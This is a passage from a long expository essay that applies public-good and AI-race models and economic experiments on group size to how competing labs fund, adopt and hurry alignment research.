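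The largest lab can solve that problem by giving money to the smallest. A transfer of 10 raises the weakest-link ceiling from 20 to 25, although the same transfer lowered total funding under summation. If the labs reach the ceiling both before and after the transfer, the payoffs become 1,625, 875 and 625, so even the largest lab is slightly better off.

Under weakest-link, a poorer entrant lowers the highest equilibrium. A start-up with resources of 20 would never give more than 10, and if all the labs gave only 10, the largest lab's payoff would fall from 1,600 to 900. Under summation, the same start-up would make no difference. The table compares the amount that counts under each rule, using the highest equilibrium for weakest-link.

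| | Summation | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (100, 60, 40) | 53.3 | 50 or 30 | 20 |
| Entrant with 70 | 57.5 | 50, 35 or 30 | 20 |
| Entrant with 20 | 53.3 | 50 or 30 | 10 |
| Two largest merge | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Largest splits in two | 40 | 30, 25 or 20 | 20 |

Merging the two largest labs helps most when safety depends on the best result (best-shot), because it also removes the risk that the wrong lab pays for the research. It has no effect when safety depends on the weakest lab (weakest-link), because the smallest lab has no more money than before.

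### When several labs must take part

Some goods need a minimum number of contributors. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) model a group of n identical members who each decide whether to make a fixed contribution. Everyone benefits if at least k members contribute, and contributors don't get their money back if too few do.

The members can't arrange who will contribute, so each does so with the same probability, p. A contribution is worth making only if it might be the deciding one, which happens when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members contribute. In equilibrium, the chance of this equals c, the cost of contributing as a share of the benefit:

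(n − 1 choose k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k) = c.

This equation can have two solutions, and nobody contributing is always an equilibrium. Nöldeke and Peña study the best of these outcomes and prove that as the group grows, each member becomes less likely to contribute, the group becomes less likely to get the good, and each member's expected payoff falls.

Suppose that a safety method becomes useful only after two labs have tested it, and that testing costs each lab a fifth of what the result is worth to that lab. With three labs, each tests with 89 per cent probability, and the chance that at least two do is 96 per cent. That chance falls to 82 per cent with seven labs and 74 per cent with thirty, but it never falls below 72 per cent, however many labs join.

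If the method needs six testers and the cost stays the same, the chance of success declines as the group grows, to 47 per cent in a group of 22. In any larger group nobody contributes, so the chance drops to zero.

Oliver and Marwell's larger groups did better because each user had a fixed chance of being willing to pay. Here that chance falls with group size, since each member has more reason to think that others will contribute. The result supports Olson's claim about likelihood, but only under strict assumptions. The same game also has equilibria in which exactly k members contribute and the rest do nothing. Nöldeke and Peña set these aside because members would need to know who is supposed to contribute. A few well-known labs that deal with each other for years could probably work that out. Nöldeke and Peña also point out that when members have private information about costs and benefits,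 a larger group may be more or less likely to get the good, even if one volunteer is enough.

### What people do under each rule

People in public-good experiments usually free ride less than theory predicts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) suggested that one reason might be that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of people's contributions. They expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot, and tested both along with summation. The results strongly confirmed their predictions for all three rules when people chose in turn, but only partly when people chose at the same time.

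The order of moves matters. Suppose only the two larger labs are involved. Under weakest-link, the first to move can give 30 and expect the other to match it, so they avoid the lower equilibria, but under best-shot, the first to move can give nothing and leave the other to pay. Labs can see each other's papers more easily than each other's budgets, so their situation is somewhere between the two experimental versions.

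Later experiments on weakest-link goods found a strong effect of group size. In the usual game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and everyone earns more the higher the group's lowest number is. Picking above that lowest number reduces a player's own earnings. With one set of payoffs, players earn 90 cents each if all pick 7 and 30 cents each if all pick 1, but someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 loses 30 cents. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected fifth-round results from five earlier studies.

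| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

In theory, group size shouldn't matter, because everyone picking 7 is an equilibrium in a group of any size, but players in larger groups have more reason to doubt that everyone will do it. If each other player has a 90 per cent chance of picking 7, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent in a pair, 53 per cent in a group of seven and 23 per cent in a group of fifteen. So the prediction that weakest-link goods come closest to the efficient level holds up well for pairs but fails badly for groups of six or more.

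Weber found that large groups could sometimes do well if they started small. He began with pairs and gradually added people until there were twelve. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen the earlier results. Three of the nine reached twelve members with the lowest choice still at 7, and two more kept it at 3 or above for at least two rounds. In three other groups, the newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results, and the lowest choice fell to 1 before the groups reached full size. It also fell to 1 in all five groups that had twelve members from the start.

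People did better still when they could choose whom to interact with, reaching the fully efficient outcome in Riedl, Rohde and Strobel's *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2016). In an earlier version, Riedl and colleagues report that this happened whatever the group size. In the early rounds, people who made high choices excluded those who made low ones, who then raised their choices.

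### Which rule fits which part of alignment

Discovering a method looks most like a best-shot good. After Anthropic had published Constitutional AI, a rival would have added little by publishing a slightly worse version that it had developed independently. If best-shot is the right rule, the strongest single research effort is the one to watch, and many modest efforts cannot replace it.

The best-shot model describes finished methods better than the search for them, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will work. Suppose three labs try different approaches, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 30 per cent with one lab, 51 per cent with two and 66 per cent with all three. Each extra lab adds less than the one before, so the search is closer to summation with diminishing returns. Labs also build on each other's partial results.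 The best-shot model probably fits best where an experiment works only at large scale, so that one well-funded attempt can do what several small ones can't.

Replication is closer to a threshold good. When a lab reports that its training method works on its own models, other labs can't tell whether the result depends on something peculiar to those models. A second or third group that tries the method elsewhere can largely settle the question, and a tenth adds much less. Summation seems a better rule for testing models for dangerous behaviour, because each new set of tests may find a fault that the others missed.

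Nöldeke and Peña's waiting problem may also be milder for replication than their model implies. Outside researchers have already tested Constitutional AI, and academics have their own reasons to try a well-known method, such as publishing the results.

Adoption, meaning labs' use of good alignment methods in the models they deploy, is the best candidate for a weakest-link good. If one badly aligned model could cause a disaster that harms everyone, the least careful lab determines how safe they all are. Spending on adoption isn't alignment funding, but published research protects nobody until labs use it. Under summation, a lab that gives nothing to open research doesn't reduce the total, but it could make everyone less safe if it also fails to use what others have published.

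This gives the largest lab a reason to make its methods cheap to adopt. If an open tool halved the smallest lab's cost of reaching any given level of safety, that lab would be willing to go as high as 40, and the middle lab's maximum of 30 would become the limit. The largest lab's payoff would rise from 1,600 to 2,100, so it would gain from paying up to 16.7 for the tool, even if the tool didn't lower its own costs.

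The experiments give reason to worry about adoption by AI labs, since coordination is already unreliable with three participants and usually fails with seven. Labs do have some advantages over the people in those experiments, because they can talk to each other and a new lab can find out what the existing ones do. But labs would find it harder to use exclusion. In the experiments, shutting someone out meant that their low choices no longer affected the group. AI labs could refuse to work with a careless developer, but that wouldn't protect them from a disaster its model caused.

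Weakest-link may still be too strict a rule for adoption. A careless lab with a weak model and few users can do less damage than a careless lab at the frontier. Hirshleifer describes intermediate cases in which every contribution counts but the smallest counts most. If the weights were 1 for the smallest contribution, a half for the middle one and a quarter for the largest, contributions of 10, 20 and 40 would count as 30, compared with 10 under weakest-link and 70 under summation. For AI, weights based on how capable and widely used each lab's models are might make more sense.

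Much also depends on whether safe models can protect people from unsafe ones. If the leading labs' systems could detect and contain a dangerous model built elsewhere, extra safety effort at those labs would partly make up for too little at the weakest lab. If a dangerous model could do irreversible damage before anyone contained it, the weakest-link rule would apply almost in full, at least among labs whose models could do such damage.

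## What changes when the contributors are racing each other?

Real labs care how much money their rivals keep for themselves, because a rival with more money can buy more chips and build better AI. The models so far leave this out. Economists have started to model AI companies as competitors in a race, but they disagree about whether more labs make the race more dangerous. They disagree partly because some use "safety" to mean research that every lab uses, while others mean precautions that a lab takes with its own systems.

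### Giving when market share matters

A small change to the running example brings in rivalry. Suppose that a lab spends everything it keeps on capabilities, and that its payoff is its share of all capability spending multiplied by total alignment funding:

payoff = (x/X) × G,

where X is what all the labs together spend on capabilities. The labs are competing for a market of fixed size, and alignment research makes it more likely that the market survives. This is an illustration, not an estimate of how labs behave.

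Let x be what one lab keeps for itself, X what all the labs keep, and G their total funding of alignment research. Without rivalry, a lab that gives one more unit loses a fraction 1/x of its payoff because it keeps less, and gains a fraction 1/G because total funding rises. With rivalry, it loses only 1/x − 1/X, because keeping less also reduces X. With n equal labs, this loss is (n − 1)/X. Each lab gives until the loss equals the gain of 1/G, so X = (n − 1)G. The labs' combined resources, X + G, therefore equal nG, and total funding is the combined resources divided by n.

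If each lab has resources of 100, total funding is therefore 100 for any number of labs, and each gives 100/n. If the labs divide a fixed pool W, total funding is W/n. The table uses a pool of 100 and repeats the earlier figures for labs that are not rivals.

| Total alignment funding | 1 lab | 2 labs | 5 labs | 10 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New money, not rivals | 50 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 90.9 |
| New money, rivals | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
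| Fixed pool, not rivals | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| Fixed pool, rivals | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

(A lone lab has the whole market however little it spends on capabilities, so in the model it gives practically everything. No real company would.)

Rivals give more to alignment research than non-rivals here because a lab's share of capability spending grows more slowly than the spending itself. A lab that accounts for half of all capability spending and raises its own by 1 per cent raises its share by only about 0.5 per cent. With ten equal labs the figure is 0.9 per cent, so the effect fades as labs are added, and the totals given by rivals and non-rivals converge.

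The rivals still fall further short of what would suit them as a group. Their market shares always add up to one, so their combined payoff is simply G, and they would do best together by putting almost everything into alignment. Two rivals reach 50 per cent of that level and ten reach 10 per cent, compared with 67 and 18 per cent for labs that aren't rivals. (This counts capability spending as pure waste from the labs' joint point of view. In reality better models also make the market bigger.)

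The constant total of 100 depends on the labs being as generous as in the running example. With the smaller weight of 1/19 on ln G, two rivals fund 10.0 in total, five fund 6.5 and ten fund 5.8, even though every lab brings new money. A new lab makes each existing lab's capability spending less self-defeating, so the existing labs shift money away from alignment. If the new lab cares little about alignment, it doesn't contribute enough to make up for that shift.

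Rivalry can also push funding below the non-rival level if small leads matter more. Suppose market share depends on the square of capability spending, so that a lab that spends twice as much as its only rival gets 80 per cent of the market instead of 67. With the original weights, total funding is then 66.7 with two labs, 60 with three and 52.6 with ten, whereas non-rival labs would fund 75 with three and 90.9 with ten. How decisive a lead is therefore matters more than the fact that labs compete.

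Rivals are also less willing to make up for each other's cuts. Suppose two labs each have resources of 100 and give 50 to alignment. If one moves 10 from alignment to capabilities, the other raises its contribution by only about 0.5, whereas a non-rival would have made up half of the cut. The lower alignment total gives the second lab a reason to contribute more, but its rival's extra capability spending gives it an almost equal reason to shift resources to capabilities too.

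### Could two rivals agree to give more?

Both of these labs would be better off if each gave 80. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse this kind of temptation for two companies that each choose between developing responsibly and cutting corners. A company does better by cooperating if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

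Here p is the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only its rival cooperates, and d if neither cooperates.

Each term in the inequality corresponds to something that could make cooperation more likely. Companies might trust each other more, gain more when they all cooperate, lose less when they cooperate but a rival doesn't, gain less from not cooperating when a rival does, or lose more when nobody cooperates.

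In the example, let cooperating mean giving 80 and not cooperating mean giving 50. A lab's payoff is then 80 if both cooperate (a), 37 if it cooperates alone (b), 93 if only its rival cooperates (c) and 50 if neither does (d). A lab earns more by giving 50 whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust will make it cooperate. Trust matters only if the advantage of cheating is small enough. Suppose customers deserted a lab that took advantage of a more careful rival, cutting c to 70. Each lab would then cooperate if it thought the other at least 56 per cent likely to do so.

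Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They assume at least a moderate advantage from being first, which they say may not exist in AI, and they treat cooperation as all or nothing. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also retaliate, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

### When each lab chooses its own precautions

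The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not include shared research. Each of n teams receives a random level of capability between zero and µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's "enmity", e, measures how bad it thinks a rival's success would be, from 0 (no worse than its own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

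If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that is above 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. Each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of caution, but the gain from edging ahead is the same.

What the teams know turns out to matter as much as how many there are. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for an enmity of 0.5:

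| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

By dropping its precautions, a team can overcome any gap in capability when µ is 1, but only a fifth of the largest possible gap when µ is 5. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

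The model leaves out money and time. The only drawback of precautions is that they set a team back in the race, and each team chooses its level of precaution once. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model doesn't cover the harm that a losing lab's system might do.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race in which any lab's system could cause a catastrophe, and separates two reasons to hurry. A lab that speeds up bears only part of the risk it adds, because all the labs share the danger, and it also improves its own chance of winning a commercial prize. In the paper's main example, labs spend 11 per cent of their compute on capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81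 per cent with four.

These percentages are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper sets the strength of the contest so that three labs spend exactly 50 per cent on research. It also assumes that adding a lab doesn't make the industry more dangerous at a given pace. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure from the contest peaks at three labs and then falls. Total risk still rises in the paper's calculations, which go up to five labs, because more labs are running dangerous systems.

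In that model, a new lab brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and finds that when there are more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.) Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, this is because a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

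The effect of money changes at the same number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each can afford more of both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. In the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model, by contrast, extra money for every lab always raises alignment funding.

### Why two rivals might be the worst number

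More competitors do not make the outcome worse in every model of a race. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a later contest for a prize, but the loosest choice by any player determines the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Safety is therefore a weakest-link good, as adoption of alignment methods may be.

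In equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, because a player that was more careful than the rest would lower its chance of winning without making anyone safer. For the same reason, having no restrictions is always an equilibrium. The player that most wants to win limits how careful an equilibrium can be, because it is the most tempted to loosen its restrictions. In the earlier weakest-link example, the poorest lab set this limit, but here a rich and ambitious lab could set it.

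Let π be the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, where 1 means that they are equally large. The pressure to loosen restrictions is then proportional to

(n − 1)π / (n(n + π)).

If π is 0.5, this is 0.100 with two players, 0.095 with three and 0.043 with ten. A small extra advantage is less likely to decide the contest when there are many rivals. But two is the worst number of players only if π is below 1. If winning is worth three times as much as avoiding a catastrophe, for example, the pressure is highest with three players.

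Polborn's players become more careful in larger groups, while the labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* usually become less careful. The difference seems to come mainly from how much of the added danger a lab expects to cause. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than everyone else causes all of the added risk to itself and the others, however many there are. In the main version of the other paper's model, each of n labs contributes only 1/n of the industry's danger, so its own caution matters less as more labs join.

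For AI, the answer probably depends on the kind of accident. If any catastrophe is likely to come from the most reckless lab's model, Polborn's version fits better, and merging three labs into two might do harm. If the danger builds up as many labs push ahead, extra labs weaken each lab's reason to be careful.

### When safety knowledge is shared

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms share the risk of a disaster and benefit equally from safety progress. That progress steadily raises a threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, and a disaster becomes possible only if either firm goes above it. Each firm chooses how fast to advance at every moment and can see what the other has done.

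The firms race if running ahead of the threshold is only slightly dangerous and hold back if it is very dangerous. When they hold back, the leader lets the follower catch up, and both then advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both equilibria. Both firms may prefer holding back, but neither can get there alone, because a firm that slows down against a rival determined to race only gives up its lead.

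Faster safety progress makes holding back easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth and so gains less by racing ahead. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. If safety advances at half of the firms' top speed, holding back becomes possible once the rate of disaster reaches 0.5, and a race by both firms stops being an equilibrium above 1. If safety advances at nine tenths of top speed, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

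Published alignment research might therefore reduce danger directly and also reduce what rivals lose by slowing down, but neither firm in the model can pay for more of it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is less encouraging about the effect of better safety knowledge in a race. Suppose that a month of safety research yields 25 per cent more knowledge for every lab. If the labs kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead, they use part of the extra safety to race faster, raising capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their compute, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

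The same paper finds that publishing capability results could stop the race. If every lab shared its capability results immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Delayed or partial publication would preserve some of the race. A lab that publishes only its alignment work helps its rivals with safety but does not change the race.

### Developers and their customers

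Companies also share safety work along a supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a model and several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider's safety training benefits every firm. Each firm can also train the model further for its own use, which helps nobody else.

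The firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm whose chatbot causes fewer costly accidents can take customers from its competitors, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch between firms. If there are three firms and their products have a substitutability of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then by Tsoy's formulas each firm values a cut in its accident costs 67 per cent more than the industry does.

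The provider, however, may invest too little in safety, because it bargains with each firm over the price of access and receives only part of what that work is worth to them. All the firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but separate bargaining doesn't produce such a payment.

Adding firms has opposite effects on the two kinds of safety work. The provider does more because more customers benefit and pay. Each firm aims for a lower level of safety because a smaller market share leaves it with less profit to protect. The combined level of safety falls at first as firms join, then rises once there are enough of them for the provider's work to dominate.

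Like Tsoy's provider, a frontier lab can charge customers for a safer model, but it can't charge rival labs for reading its papers. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic output or bad advice. A profit motive that reduces these errors may do little to prevent a disaster that would affect companies that never bought the model.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a developer free rides on safety work that the law requires of its customer. A general-purpose developer makes a model somewhat safe, and a specialist then makes it safer and sells it. They share the revenue, which rises with safety. In a simple version with equal revenue shares and equal costs, each adds 0.5 units of safety, for a total of 1. If a rule requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, the developer can do nothing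 and leave the specialist to supply all 0.9. The developer saves money, but the product is less safe than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements on both parties can avoid this. Tsoy finds no backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to how the two papers model safety costs, competition and bargaining.

### Shared research and private precautions

The models differ in what they count as safety, so their results for adding labs don't all answer the same question.

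| Model | What safety is | Effect of adding competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-share example | Research that all labs use | Total constant with new money, or falling if labs are less generous; falls with a fixed pool |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Shared progress that firms can't affect | Not studied (two firms only) |
| Tsoy | Provider's work shared by its customers; each firm's own work private | More shared work, less private work |
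| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's own precautions | Usually more danger |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Each lab's own safety research, at a fixed share of compute | More danger in the cases calculated |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm's own safety spending | More danger with a fixed pool |
| Polborn | Each player's own restraint | Less recklessness beyond two or three players |

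None of the published models has rival labs deciding how much to put into research that all of them can use. The dangers of crowded races in these models mostly concern testing, release decisions and speed. A new lab with its own money might not reduce funding for alignment research, but it could still make every lab apply that research more hastily. A merger that made labs more careful wouldn't necessarily lead them to publish more.

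### What labs know about each other

Rivals that hold back need to know whether the others are doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh study the delay between a firm building a model and its rival seeing it. A firm that secretly speeds up keeps the lead it gained before its rival could respond. If the danger is moderate, the firms can sustain restraint only when the delay is short, but if the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay is.

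Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, since the teams in their model are safest when they know least. Those teams act only once, so a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety and no chance to retaliate later. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, which is nearer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting. Secrecy might still help near the end of a race, if the labs thought the next model would decide the winner.

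Slowing down alone may or may not help, depending on how rivals respond. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the value of the prize. With three equal labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that.

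It is also unclear whether a greater danger makes labs more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because the same risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. That makes sense for a lab that expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but less sense if the lab's own restraint would lower the risk, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a high enough danger ends the race.

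In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The results did not support the preregistered comparison between risk levels, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not explain their choices.

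Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the weakest teams take the most risks when teams know only their own capability. If companies behave like the experiment's participants, the labs trying to catch up are the most likely to neglect safety, and most new labs start out behind. But the experiment used pairs, so it can't show whether a third or tenth competitor would change anyone's behaviour.

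## Do people give less in larger groups?

Economists have run public-good experiments with groups of two to a thousand people. On the whole, people in larger groups do not give a smaller share of their money, and they often give a larger share when each contribution brings the giver little in return. Small groups have given a larger share mainly when the same few people played together repeatedly and got back most of what they gave. Frontier labs resemble those small groups in some ways, though companies may not behave like the students who took part.

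### The standard experiment

Each player receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. In *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013), each player had 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token earned its owner 4 points if it went into the private account, or earned every group member, including its owner, 3 points if it went into the group account.

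The marginal per-capita return is what a player gets back from the group account for each point given up. Here it is 0.75, because a player gives up 4 points per token and gets 3 back. If the return is below 1, a player who cares only about points should give nothing, however many people are in the group. But in a group of four, each token given earns the group 12 points, so the group does best if everyone gives everything. The percentage of tokens that a group gives is therefore also its percentage of the efficient level.

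In the running example, the smallest lab has a return of exactly 0.75, because one more unit of alignment funding costs it 1 and is worth 0.75 to it. With the smaller weight of 1/19 on ln G, the return is 0.63 for the middle lab and 0.42 for the smallest. The theory predicts that these labs will free ride, and the experiments test whether people in the same position do. The experiments are less informative about a lab that already contributes for its own benefit, because no player in them has a selfish reason to give.

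### Changing the size without changing the return

Adding players can lower each member's return from giving. If a token in the group account is worth three private tokens to the whole group, whatever its size, each member gets back 0.75 private tokens in a group of four but only 0.3 in a group of ten. If people give less in the larger group, the cause could be the group's size or the lower return. Isaac and Walker (1988) separated these effects in *Group size effects in public goods provision* by testing both returns in both group sizes.

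Over ten rounds, groups of four with a return of 0.75 gave 50 per cent of their tokens, while groups of ten with a return of 0.3 gave 29 per cent. The lower return caused this difference. With a return of 0.75, groups of ten gave almost as much as groups of four, and with a return of 0.3, groups of ten gave more than twice as much as groups of four.

In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100. Their laboratories couldn't seat that many people, so they spread the ten rounds over several weeks and let students log in to make each decision. Most players earned up to three extra points on their course grade instead of cash. The table gives the average contributions in both experiments, as calculated by Nosenzo and colleagues from the original data.

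| | Return | Groups of 4 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 40 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 | 13% | 29% | – | – |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | 50% | 46% | – | – |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

The largest groups gave more than twice as much as groups of four at the lower return, but size made no clear difference at the higher return. Three groups of 40 that played for cash gave even more than those that played for grades. The figures for large groups probably understate people's willingness to give, because the rules counted anyone who missed a round as giving nothing. In the later rounds, 35 to 45 per cent of players in groups of 100 missed their turn.

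Group size may matter only at the lower return because more people have to give there before a giver breaks even. With a return of 0.3, three people who each give a token get back 0.9 each, and four get back 1.2. A single free rider in a group of four therefore leaves the others worse off than if nobody had given, while a giver in a group of 100 needs only three of the other 99 to give. With a return of 0.75, one other giver is enough in a group of any size.

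Olson's claims about totals need a separate calculation. Every player in the 1994 experiment had 50 tokens a round, so a group of four with a return of 0.75 gave 43 per cent of 200 tokens, or 86. A group of ten with a return of 0.3 gave 26 per cent of 500, or 130. Dividing the benefit among more people lowered the share they gave, as Olson would expect, but the total rose because each extra player brought new tokens. If the players had split a fixed pool of tokens and given the same shares, the total would have fallen by about two fifths.

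### When one gift hardly matters

Olson was most pessimistic about latent groups, in which one member's gift makes no noticeable difference. A return of 0.3 is too high to represent them. For *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 students could play together for cash. In some groups the return was 0.02, so a student who gave a euro got back 2 cents.

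| Group size | Return | Round 1 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 gave nearly as much as groups of eight with a return of 0.25, and the difference was not statistically significant. Raising the return from 0.02 to 0.04 added about 9 percentage points to average giving, while increasing the group size from 60 to 100 added only 2 or 3. Olson's prediction seems to fit groups better after they have played for a while, since the large groups gave less than a tenth of their money by the last round.

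Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give more when it is obvious that everyone would gain if everyone gave. They measure how obvious this is by the gap between the return and 1/n, where n is the group size and 1/n is the return at which the group as a whole gets back exactly what a member gives. Groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 both have a gap of 0.01, and gave 12 and 13 per cent respectively. Across 13 combinations of size and return, this gap predicted giving better than size or return alone in most of their statistical tests.

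A more recent experiment found no clear effect of size even when more people divided the same benefit. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Beliefs to Explain Group Size and MPCR*, put 600 people online into groups of 3 or 30 to make a single contribution. A gift had the same total value to a group of either size, so each person's return was ten times lower in the larger groups. When the total value was 1.2 times the gift, people gave 42 per cent of their tokens in groups of 3 and 40 per cent in groups of 30. When it was 2.4 times the gift, they gave 48 and 47 per cent. Because these players made only one decision, they could not cut back after being disappointed by what others gave.

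### Groups of two to eight

The experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues used groups closest in size to the number of frontier labs. It involved 364 students in Nottingham, each of whom stayed in the same group for all ten rounds.

| Group size | Return | Round 1 | Round 10 | All ten rounds | Tokens per round from the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 77% | 27% | 72% | 29 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 71% | 25% | 55% | 33 |
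| 4 | 0.75 | 74% | 31% | 65% | 52 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 77% | 19% | 49% | 78 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.3% | 11% | 9 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 52% | 3% | 23% | 37 |

At the higher return, groups of all sizes started out about equally generous. Pairs then kept giving at nearly the same rate until the last round, while giving in the larger groups declined, fastest in groups of eight. Pairs gave significantly more than groups of three or eight. The difference between groups of three and groups of eight could easily be due to chance, and groups of four gave more than groups of three. So the results give some reason to expect less cooperation among three labs than between two, but little reason to expect cooperation to fall much further as the number of labs grows from three to seven.

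One possible explanation is that many people give only as long as everyone else does, so a single determined free rider can start a decline in giving. If one person in five is a determined free rider, a pair has a 36 per cent chance of including at least one, a group of three 49 per cent and a group of eight 83 per cent. A player in a pair can also see more easily that free riding now may lead the other player to stop cooperating later.

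The second explanation fits what happens when people play only once. In *Conditional cooperation and group size*, Li and Noussair (2023) had 66 students make one decision in each of three group sizes, with a return of 0.7 and without learning what others had done. The students gave 25 per cent of their points in pairs, 34 per cent in groups of four and 36 per cent in groups of eight. An earlier one-shot experiment by Goeree, Holt and Laury found pairs slightly more generous than groups of four, but the difference was not significant. Most of the advantage of pairs seems to come from playing together repeatedly.

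Pooled experiments show no strong effect in either direction. Nosenzo and colleagues cite a 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments in which larger groups gave slightly more. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analysed 2,340 records from public-good games and prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating although all would gain if everyone cooperated. They found a slightly negative effect of group size that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averaging over such different games can hide effects that cancel out, like those Nosenzo and colleagues found at the two returns.

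### Why people give when theory predicts nothing

Much of the giving seems to be reciprocity. To measure it, experimenters ask people how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. In their first study, which used groups of three and nine, Gächter and Marino Fages found that 81 per cent of people gave more when others did, and 5 per cent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. These shares were similar in both group sizes. Li and Noussair classified fewer people as conditional cooperators, between 45 and 48 per cent, but that share also hardly changed with group size.

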